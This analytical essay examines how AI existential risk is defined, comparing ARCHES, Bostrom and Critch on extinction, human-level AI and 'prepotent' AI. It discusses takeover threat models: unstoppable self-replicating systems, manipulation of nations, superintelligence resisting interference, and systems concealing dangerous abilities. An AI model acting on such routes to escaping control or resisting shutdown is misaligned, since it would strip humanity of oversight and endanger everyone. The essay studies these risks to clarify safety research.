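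Suffering can also undermine the use of extinction as a benchmark. If happiness has an upper limit but suffering has none, the worst possible future in the accessible universe might be more than 10²² times as bad as a wonderful future is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that, on this view, even a tiny chance of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so extinction would be better.

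Voluntary extinction would end humanity without killing anyone. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no more children and lives out a full life. Nothing is lost if only present people count, but if future lives count equally, the loss is a trillion lives, or 99% of the loss in a war that kills everybody. A totalist applying Critch's definition would therefore include this outcome, but somebody with a simple person-affecting view would not. Bostrom includes it if it happens prematurely.

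Critch and Krueger mostly set aside "willful" extinction, and suggest that careful readers may need to take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction. But their description of willful extinction includes more than a free choice to go extinct. It covers any path on which humanity could have saved itself at every point but never did. People might fail to act because they were distracted or because each country was waiting for another, and few would call that voluntary.

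The last case is replacement, which requires deciding who counts as human. Critch and Krueger cite Hans Moravec, who described digital emulations of people in 1988, and Robin Hanson, who in 2016 imagined an economy in which emulations do most of the work. Suppose such copies replace all biological humans, and the trillion future lives are digital. If the copies are conscious and each person survives as a copy, nobody has died. If the copies are conscious but are new people, 8 billion people have died but the trillion future lives still happen. That is as bad as extinction if only present people count, but less than 1% as bad if future lives count equally. If the copies aren't conscious, the loss is the same as in extinction.

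ARCHES takes no position on which outcomes are comparable to human extinction. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the survivors to be biological, but he would count a civilisation made up only of unconscious machines as a catastrophe. However rich and capable it was, nobody would be able to enjoy it, so nearly all its potential would be wasted.

The same applies to AI successors that are not copies of anyone, although Greaves notes that even machines without feelings might be acceptable if they created great numbers of other beings with good lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an AI takeover that killed every human would not end the civilisation humans began. If conscious machines killed every human and then flourished, ARCHES would call it extinction, but on Bostrom's wording it might not be an existential catastrophe. Critch's definition gives the expected answer only if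 "humanity" means humans and not their successors.

In the discussion under Arepo's post, one commenter complained that phrases such as "future people" make readers think only of humans, even when the writer means all sentient beings. Another distinguished the value humans can experience from the value they can create. Critch's phrase "risks to humanity" fits the value humans experience more naturally. Someone who cares mainly about the value humans create would worry less about who lives in the future than about whether anyone is left to make it good.

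The table gives the verdicts of ARCHES, Critch's definition and Bostrom's definition, in that order, with replacement split into two rows.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Comparable to extinction or worse | Extinction or lost potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-extinction with full recovery | No | Yes if only present people count, no if future lives count equally | No |
| Permanent worldwide tyranny | No | Yes if life under it is bad enough | Yes if the loss of potential is drastic |
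| Comfortable but permanent disempowerment | No | Depends on the value of self-government and of the futures given up | Probably, unless the AI systems themselves flourish |
| Vast, lasting suffering | No | Yes if the victims are human | Yes if it is permanent and leaves little of value |
| Voluntary extinction | Mostly set aside | Yes for a totalist, no on a simple person-affecting view | Yes if premature |
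| Replacement by digital copies | Left open | Depends on whether the copies are conscious, and on who counts as human | No if they flourish, yes if they are unconscious |
| Replacement by AI successors | Yes | Yes, unless "humanity" includes the successors | No if they flourish, yes if they are unconscious |

### Why ARCHES stopped at extinction

Critch and Krueger restricted ARCHES to extinction because it is concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. They think that considering other global catastrophes from AI involves a great deal of speculation, and that computer scientists can have a more focused discussion when they share a definite goal.

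They also point out that on almost any account of what benefits humanity, a beneficial system would leave humanity able to avoid extinction. People with very different ideas of a good future can therefore work together to prevent extinction.

This seems right but incomplete. Someone who counts only present people and someone who also counts a trillion future lives both want to avoid extinction, but they disagree enormously about how bad it would be, and so about how much to spend on preventing it. Reducing its probability by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives to the first and about a million to the second.

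The claim that the extinction-only definition is concrete is a little weaker. The definition clearly excludes tyranny, disempowerment and suffering, because people are still alive. It is least clear about voluntary extinction and digital copies, where there may be no biological humans left. For most researchers working on present systems, however, those cases are remote enough to ignore.

A more serious problem is that the restriction to extinction leaves out other outcomes society should avoid. An AI system that kept people alive in a reserve forever would satisfy the goal of preventing extinction, and so would one that kept a dictator in power forever. Some precautions against extinction could make such outcomes more likely. A worldwide surveillance system might stop terrorists from building a deadly virus but also make tyranny much easier to maintain. Someone who looked only at extinction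 would count the protection from the virus and overlook the risk of tyranny. The restriction is therefore more useful for choosing computer science research topics than for deciding what society should avoid.

### Whether extinction is the right benchmark

Widening the definition from extinction to comparable outcomes does not fully solve this problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which new bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in less diversity and more authoritarian control, reducing the value of the future by 5% for as long as civilisation lasts.

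The paper divides the effect of any action *x* into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing in particular, a world government would raise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe from 0.99 to 1, but lower the expected value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe from 100 to 95. Preventing extinction adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and making the future worse adds 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the overall effect is −4. But a 5% loss is much less bad than extinction, so anyone who only wanted to minimise existential risk would still choose the government.

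Concentrating on existential risk makes sense if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom has said that the concept is most useful in that case. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures probably vary more than this. Groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, and the value of the future could then fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group controlled.

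The paper argues that extinction is not the only outcome with lasting effects, because advanced AI could prevent dictatorships and changes in values from fading as they otherwise might. A system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, store backups, and check later versions against the originals to make sure its goals had not changed. It is very hard to know whether any institution could last for millions of years.

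MacAskill considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, but the future it then gets is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of that future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

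MacAskill offers these figures as an illustration, though they are close to his own views. The ratio is very sensitive to them, rising from 36 to 361 if survival is 95% likely and surviving futures are 5% as good as the best. He also acknowledges that improving the quality of the future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

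If MacAskill is even roughly right, judging whether an outcome is comparable to extinction requires a baseline as well as a theory of value. It seems most sensible to compare the outcome with the future we could otherwise have expected, as Greaves does, so that a merely decent future is not a catastrophe. The alternative is to compare it with the best possible future. On MacAskill's figures, extinction destroys a future worth 10% of the best one, and falling short of the best loses the other 90%. AI that left humanity safe and moderately happy, but permanently unable to do better, could then be nine times as bad as extinction, and it would be strange to call that outcome a risk to humanity.

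Bostrom's account is more vulnerable to this problem. He calls a technologically mature future dismally flawed if it realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and 10% is arguably a small part. MacAskill's typical surviving future would then count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could improve it later. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about *Beyond Existential Risk*, uses similar reasoning to defend the older concept, suggesting that most harmful lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes because they would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. This may be true, but the term would then cover some futures that their inhabitants thought were wonderful.

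Arepo prefers to ask separately how long civilisation lasts and how good life in it is. *Beyond Existential Risk* instead proposes a much lower threshold, recommending attention to "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. If future lives count equally, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, followed by a full recovery, would lose about 0.8% as much value as extinction. That loss is far too small to be comparable to extinction, but it meets the 0.1% threshold.

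## Why the definition does not mention human-level intelligence

Critch's definition specifies how bad the outcome must be but sets no minimum level of intelligence for the AI. This omission needs a defence because many people who worry about existential risk have in mind machines that equal or surpass us. A central theme of Critch and Krueger's ARCHES is that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Writers often use these terms loosely, but strictly defined, they refer to different kinds of machine.

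### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his condition that programs must have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. His sample of jobs in the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) includes manual jobs, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, as well as computer programmer and marriage counsellor.

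Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) defined this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the public, uses the same term for an easier standard, which requires machines to beat the median human at almost all tasks that are economically relevant today.

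AGI has no agreed definition. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and criticizes companies for using a much lower bar when they announce that AGI is near. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on the future of paid work, uses AGI to mean machines that outdo people at every economically useful task, which is close to the researchers' high-level machine intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a more exact definition. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

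Critch and Krueger quote Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science.

| Term | Tasks | Standard of comparison | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (employment test) | Economically important jobs, including manual ones | People who do those jobs | None |
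| High-level machine intelligence (surveys of researchers) | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| High-level machine intelligence (survey of the public) | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human | None |
| AGI (forecasting panel) | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile | Five times the cost of human labour |
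| Superintelligence | Practically every field | The best human brains | None |

An AI service that did office work better than almost any professional, at three times the cost, would count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It would not meet Grace and colleagues' definition of high-level machine intelligence, because it would cost too much and couldn't fold laundry. Robots slightly better than the median person at nearly every job would meet GovAI's standard but not the institute's. A superintelligence without a body might fail Nilsson's test, because it could not wash dishes until someone built the robots it designed.

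### The argument for leaving it out

The case for omitting human-level intelligence from the definition has three premises:

1. A safety goal should name the harm that people want to prevent, and exclude a possible cause of that harm only for a good reason.
2. Human-level generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to pose an existential danger.
3. People disagree about which systems are human-level and have no reliable way to find out, so a definition that required it would have an unsettled scope.

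Safety fields often limit the causes they consider. Nuclear safety and aviation safety each deal with one technology, and AI existential safety leaves out asteroids. These limits make sense because different causes require different work. Someone who can make a reactor safe can't necessarily deflect an asteroid. Limiting the field to systems at or above human level would need a similar justification. If a system just below that level could kill everyone in the same way as one just above it, the limit would exclude part of the same problem.

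The goal has to be defined by the harm before companies and regulators set capability thresholds, because they can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what harm it is supposed to prevent. They still have good reason to use thresholds, since people can test a system's abilities before releasing it but may not learn that it can cause a catastrophe until it does.

The second premise requires examples of dangerous AI below human level and harmless AI at human level. Of the examples in this table, only the self-driving car is known to exist.

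| | Existential danger | No existential danger |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level or above | A superintelligence that nobody can stop and whose goals conflict with human survival | A single human-level system, slow and expensive to run, which its operators can switch off |
| Below human level | Software that copies itself and uses up the Earth's resources before people can respond | A self-driving car |

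Human-level intelligence is not sufficient to make a system an existential risk. Every ordinary person has it, and hardly anyone could end humanity. One machine with the same abilities would not be much more dangerous if its operators kept control of it. The danger could be greater if anyone who can run one copy can run a million, or if the machine meets the researchers' definition, since it would then be better than any human weapons designer at designing weapons. Even so, 68% of the respondents in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

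Whether an AI needs human-level intelligence to pose an existential risk is more controversial. Critch and Krueger compare self-replicating AI to a virus that destroys a large organism. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense, and only has to overcome the immune system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a less intelligent thing can never destroy a more intelligent one. But it doesn't show that AI is likely to destroy humanity, because people, unlike an immune system, can work out what is happening and cut off the power.

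In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch described two common reactions among machine-learning researchers. Some asked how anyone could worry about existential risk when robots couldn't yet tie knots or fold laundry. Others thought humanity would obviously go extinct, because the field was making things smarter than us. Both reactions link the danger to machines that match or surpass people. If less capable AI could also pose an existential risk, a robot's inability to fold laundry is little reason to dismiss that risk.

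### Disagreement about which systems are human-level

Even experts don't seem to have a stable idea of human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do this for all tasks by 2047, but for all occupations only by 2116. One would expect similar dates, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

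Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs. The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates from that round as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such wording effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

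Testing actual systems for human-level intelligence is not much easier. According to MIRI's essay, leading AI researchers thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976, I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring us very close to ultraintelligence. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but general intelligence did not follow. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that people who design tests for humans assume that test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A machine may not, so passing a test can show much less about a machine than about a person.

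An alternative is to accumulate evidence, as we do when we judge people. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a proposal with increasingly difficult tiers, from adequate conversation to gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems. This is more sensible than relying on one test, but someone still has to decide how many tiers are enough.

Defining the field by a fixed benchmark score can also leave doubt about which systems it covers. Suppose AI existential safety covered only systems that scored at least 90% on a certain benchmark, and a new model scored 95% when its developer's own software connected it to the test but 60% with the standard software. Whether the field covered the model would depend on which score was used. The developer would not need to choose between the scores to ask whether the model could shut down a country's power grid.

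A shared definition does not end the disagreement either. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article about the poll, reports that 22.3% of this small sample thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it impossible.

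The weakness of the third premise is that people disagree just as much about danger. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so nearly half gave a lower chance. In practice, then, people also disagree about what Critch's definition covers. But anyone who studies existential safety has to face disagreement about danger, and a human-level condition would add disagreement about which systems are human-level without resolving the first.

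### The case for focusing on superintelligence

Some of the best-known writers on the subject think the danger comes from machines smarter than us. Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimates in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is about a 50% chance we all die because of smarter-than-human AI.

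Burden and colleagues summarise Bostrom's reasoning. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and thinks any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very intelligent system might therefore pursue a goal worthless to us. But whatever its goal, it will usually have reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from interfering.

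In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

A supporter of this view can add that humanity is good at recovering from threats it understands. If an AI system is brilliant at hacking but poor at everything else, engineers can disconnect it, governments can restrict it and others can repair the damage. A superintelligence would be better than its opponents at hacking and everything else, and could anticipate what they would try. On this view, weaker AI might cause terrible disasters, but only superintelligence could reliably prevent humanity from recovering.

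Burden and colleagues' own forecast about more capable and general systems is more modest. They wrote in 2023, when a single language model could already do arithmetic, summarise text and write essays, but most other AI systems still had one narrow use.

Weaker systems might also matter mainly because they lead to superintelligence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If AI can improve AI, the most dangerous systems could remain below human level only briefly.

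This is a serious argument, but it does not justify requiring human-level intelligence as such. A system that automated AI research could start the process even if it were useless at most other jobs. Superintelligence might also take a long time to arrive. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

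If superintelligence is nevertheless the main danger, a wide definition could do harm by drawing effort away from it. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, with 9 percentage points from superintelligence and 1 from all other AI. Suppose also that devoting all available effort to either source reduces its risk by 40%, and devoting half reduces it by 25%. Concentrating on superintelligence then removes 3.6 percentage points of risk, while dividing the effort equally removes 2.5. With 8 billion people alive, the difference is 88 million lives in expectation.

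### Scope and priorities

The natural reply is that a definition sets the scope of a field, and people can use forecasts to choose what to work on within it. Someone who believes those figures can accept Critch's definition and still work only on superintelligence. Critch himself had strong priorities within that scope. He rated research on interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, but rated research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions only 1.

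The Future of Life Institute also leaves human-level intelligence out of its definition, and treats which properties make AI systems more dangerous as a research question. Human-level generality may turn out to be one of the most important of these properties. Leaving it out of the definition makes it easier for researchers to test that claim and revise it.

Forecasts can change quickly. In 2022, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and a year later they put that date at 2047. Forecasts can also contain assumptions that other people reject. Critch and Krueger avoided starting from superintelligence, partly because Bostrom's argument that it would be unstoppable seems to assume a system that behaves roughly like a rational agent. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously maximise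 anything.

The reply is right that people can use the wide definition and still concentrate on superintelligence, but they may not do so. Labels influence which projects researchers propose and which ones funders consider, and a funder with no view about where the danger lies might well divide the money evenly. A funder who thinks superintelligence is the main danger should say so in the call for proposals.

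If AI weaker than superintelligence can cause an existential catastrophe, a definition limited to superintelligence excludes some extinctions from the field that is supposed to prevent them. If it can't, a wider definition covers the same disasters, and its only drawback is the effort people waste looking for others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI suggested in its 2020 announcement of ARCHES that AI with unstoppable effects on the whole world is likely to arrive before superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could still think there is no effort to spare for anything else, but that is a reason to work on superintelligence first rather than a reason to narrow the definition.

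## Prepotent AI: a threshold based on power instead of intelligence

Without an intelligence threshold, people still need some way to tell which AI systems could end humanity. ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, proposes a test based on power. It calls an AI system prepotent (an uncommon word for very powerful or predominant) if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is or what it is trying to do.

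"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" quotes an earlier warning about machines that nobody can stop. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is over.

### Impact and unstoppability

The impact clause requires effects at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The unstoppability clause requires that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to. Changing the transformation's character doesn't count as stopping it, so a system that was covering the continents with factories could still be unstoppable even if people could get it to build them on the seabed instead.

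A technology counts as unstoppable under this test only if humanity couldn't stop it even by unanimous agreement. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch thought we could probably give up electricity if everyone in the world decided to, though with great difficulty. He said much the same about climate change, which we could still stop if every human agreed to. In practice, eight billion people are very unlikely to all agree, so a technology can be stoppable in this sense and still continue indefinitely.

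Under this clause, it also doesn't matter how much harm stopping would do. If farms and hospitals depended so heavily on an AI technology that giving it up would starve half the world, humanity could still give it up. Yet Critch described this kind of dependence as a major way for AI to become prepotent. He may have had a looser standard in mind, because on his website he describes prepotent AI as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated effort. A technology as hard to abandon as electricity would fit that description but not the definition in ARCHES.

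### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

The impact clause roughly matches an older term, transformative AI, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced in 2016 for AI whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those effects can be good or terrible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that AI progress that disempowered all humans would count as transformative.

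Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as transformative AI that is also unstoppable. Critch illustrates the difference with a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door. If it put panels on every roof, it would end the need for fossil fuels and upset relations between states, but people could stop it by not answering the door. Unstoppable transformative AI is only a rough equivalent, however, because the impact clause, read literally, requires as much change as all of human history has produced, while a transformative system only has to cause change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

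Unsurvivable AI is AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. ARCHES mostly calls it "misaligned prepotent AI" because some readers of drafts preferred that name. Critch preferred "unsurvivable", since deciding how badly a system must behave to count as misaligned is a value judgement. Prepotent AI could in principle be survivable. Critch imagined a system that nobody can stop, but that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education and looks after humanity forever.

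The three categories therefore fit inside one another, and Critch and Krueger set out what humanity can still do after each kind of deployment.

| Deployment | What follows | What humanity may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A very large change to the whole world | Stop the change or reverse it |
| Prepotent AI | A change that nobody can stop or reverse | Steer it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Human extinction | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

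A system already in use can also move from one row to the next, and Critch and Krueger count that as a deployment too. In one of their examples, a group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to acquire that ability. A system can also become unsurvivable without changing, if a war destroys the resources people would have needed to withstand its effects. Prepotence and unsurvivability depend on humanity as well as the system, so developers can't establish either by examining the software alone.

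Critch and Krueger place one more category, extinctive AI, between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. The placement doesn't quite fit, because extinctive AI also includes systems that lead humanity to extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every point. Such systems need not be prepotent. For example, if AI-run factories slowly poisoned the air, and governments could shut them down at any time but each waited for the others, humanity might die out because of AI that was never unstoppable.

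### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI can probably be built. Humans are a product of evolution, and there is no obvious reason why something else could not surpass our control over our surroundings. They name three capabilities that might make a system prepotent.

The most demanding is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in original research and engineering. Such a system might build prepotent systems, or become prepotent itself by expanding its activities until people could no longer contend with it, as animals cannot contend with the spread of human industry. In the interview, Critch pictured a small factory that makes more factories, invents its own materials and builds robots to mine for more. By the time people want to stop it, it has nuclear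 weapons aimed at them. A system with this research ability would not be prepotent if it worked only on the projects its operators chose and they could switch it off along with everything it had built.

A system could become prepotent with much less intelligence by copying itself and using up the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this case to a virus killing a far more complex organism. The organism dies as a side effect, because the virus takes apart its cells for material to make copies of itself.

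The comparison with a virus doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. A virus uses copying machinery already present in its host's body, while a self-copying machine would have to bring its own or take over ours. Critch thought this scenario might depend on nanotechnology. He described machines covering the Earth so fast that people suffocate on them or their exhaust. He found this less plausible than technological autonomy, but didn't hold a strong view.

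Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's historical example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the influence of one man's words at a time of political turmoil. The example shows that persuasion can lead to mass murder, but it illustrates prepotence less well because other countries defeated Nazi Germany.

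In Critch's own version, an AI system wins office with convincing speeches and then brokers deals between nations. Everyone eventually wants to stop it, but whenever people start to organise, it divides them again with threats and offers. This example doesn't fit the definition well, which depends on what people could do if they suddenly agreed. If they could then cut the power, the system was stoppable all along, however unlikely the agreement was. The version in ARCHES avoids this problem if nations have already handed over their armies and power stations by the time they agree.

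### The Human Fragility Argument

Nothing so far shows that prepotent AI would kill us. Critch and Krueger's reason for expecting it to is the Human Fragility Argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can survive only within narrow physical limits on such things as oxygen, water, temperature, air pressure, radiation, poisons and food.
2. Most possible states of the Earth would break at least one of these limits.
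3. A prepotent system would change the Earth on a global scale, and nobody could stop or reverse the change.
4. So unless people make an effort to render the system safe, it will probably bring about a state that humans can't survive.

They add that more effort and better coordination would reduce the danger. But without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, it is hard to say how dangerous a given system is or how much the effort would help.

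The claim about narrow limits is hard to dispute. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to stay alive. The claim about most possible states is also true if we count every state the planet could physically be in. The claim about global change follows from the definition, but the change need not affect the air or water. A system that took over every government and left the environment alone could arguably match humanity's impact so far.

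The conclusion also requires that the system choose among the possible states more or less at random. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill us. But a prepotent system would start from a habitable Earth, and its developers would have built it for some purpose. Humanity's own transformation of the Earth meets the impact clause by definition, and we have survived it so far. Critch and Krueger partly concede the point, writing that the danger depends on the distribution from which the system is drawn and that people's safety efforts shape that distribution.

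They also argue that changes build up over time, and that with so many conditions to satisfy, at least one is likely to fail even if each failure is unlikely. If a system had an independent 5% chance of breaking each of seven limits, it would have a 30% chance of breaking at least one. With twenty limits, the chance would be 64%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a system that reliably keeps people alive must respect all the limits, while a system without that aim may break several. If everything depends on whether the developers got that one aim right, and they fail 5% of the time, the risk is about 5% however many limits there are.

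The argument is more convincing for systems that nobody recognises as prepotent, because their developers would have planned safety measures for something much less powerful. Critch and Krueger warn that selection might even favour systems that hide abilities people would find dangerous. Even then, the system would not be chosen at random. A system trained to run factories would probably transform the Earth by running factories. That might well be fatal, but because of what factories do to the planet, not because few of its possible states are habitable.

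*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect disaster than the random draw does. It describes a superintelligence that needs ever more energy and computing power, and that might capture all the sun's light or level cities to make room for data centres. This better explains why the change would be deadly, since the machines would be competing with us for the same planet. But it mostly applies to systems that pursue goals and keep finding uses for more resources, and Critch and Krueger had hoped to avoid assumptions about rational agents. Without that assumption, they can get the same competition for resources only from fast replication.

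Critch went further in the interview than ARCHES does. He said that "almost all" the prepotent AI we could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, because we would survive only if it steered the world into a narrow range of habitable futures, though he acknowledged that he might be the one who was confused. He advised against ever building prepotent AI, even to protect humanity from itself, as some people he knows would like to do.

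This advice doesn't depend on the claim about almost all prepotent AI. If people can't stop a technology once it starts to do harm, they may never be able to correct the mistake. That would be a good reason for caution even if only one prepotent system in ten were unsurvivable. But someone who thought humanity had a 30% chance of destroying itself without a guardian might still accept the 10% risk. Critch's answer to that person would have to rest partly on the value of autonomy. He suggested that, on reflection, we might decide that a system humans can't stop is fundamentally wrong, however well it looks after them.

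Such a guardian would also have to avoid fatal failures for far longer than a few decades. Critch and Krueger mention research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident, but they contrast it with Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail catastrophically. A 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year adds up to about a 5% chance within 50 years and a 63% chance within a thousand.

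### Whether prepotence is weaker than human-level AI

On his website, Critch calls prepotence a property "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" that is still enough to pose a substantial existential risk. Mathematicians call one property weaker than another if everything with the stronger property also has the weaker one, so being a rectangle is weaker than being a square. Prepotence is not weaker than human-level AI in this sense, because a single human-level system that is slow and expensive to run, and that its operators can switch off, is not prepotent.

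Critch may have meant only that prepotence is easier to achieve, but that is doubtful for technological autonomy. A system that can outperform the world's best researchers combined is far above human level in research, even if it is bad at everything else, and it might well arrive after human-level AI. Social acumen on the scale Critch described is also beyond nearly all people. Of the three capabilities, only replication speed is clearly achievable by a system with modest abilities overall.

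It seems more accurate to call the two properties independent, since a system could have either without the other. Their independence is enough for Critch's main purpose, which was to get people to address existential risk without waiting for superintelligence.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was more careful when it announced ARCHES, claiming only that prepotence is weaker than superintelligence. This is closer to the truth, because Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. But prepotence depends on what happens when people deploy a system, whereas superintelligence depends on how well it thinks, so a superintelligence that only proved theorems and let people switch it off might not be prepotent.

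*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post written in response to the interview, discusses whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent could still be an existential risk. In ARCHES, where existential risk means extinction, the answer is no, leaving aside extinctions that people could have prevented, because Critch and Krueger treat anything unsurvivable as prepotent. If existential risk also includes outcomes as bad as extinction, the answer is yes. For example, a dictator might use an obedient superintelligence to keep his regime in power permanently, and that tyranny could be as bad as extinction. The system would not be prepotent, because people could end the regime if everyone, including the dictator, agreed to.

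### A system that triggers one fatal event

Critch and Krueger's claim that any unsurvivable AI is "automatically prepotent" is less obvious than it sounds. A program with no abilities outside biology could design a virus at a terrorist's request. Even if its owners deleted it the next day, the terrorist could release the virus and kill everyone. The program would never have copied itself, deceived anyone or resisted its owners.

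The definition refers to the transformative impact, so the program counts as unstoppable if nobody can contain the virus, even if people can delete the program. Under Critch's looser description, which is about turning the AI off, the program would not be prepotent.

The impact clause is also open to interpretation. A virus that kills only humans leaves the air, water and climate much as they were, so the program qualifies only if the end of humanity counts as a change to the Earth at least as significant as the industrial revolution. That is a reasonable reading, but such a change is nothing like the physical transformation that the Human Fragility Argument describes.

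If the program does count as prepotent, the term no longer applies only to especially powerful systems. The same program would be prepotent in a world that develops vaccines slowly and harmless in one that develops them quickly. A government that searched for systems nobody could switch off would overlook it. Critch and Krueger were probably not thinking of such cases, since they say their research directions do not explicitly address weapons that people develop with the help of AI.

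It would be simpler to drop the claim that all unsurvivable AI is prepotent. "Prepotent" could then refer only to systems whose continuing activity people cannot stop, and a system that causes one fatal event would be a separate kind of danger. The three categories would no longer nest, but people would be less likely to think that a working off switch makes a system safe.

### Use of the concept since 2020

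The blog post welcomed prepotence as a concept that might be more useful than superintelligence for analysing existential risk. Its author had assumed that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe, and hoped more precise terms would help others question such assumptions.

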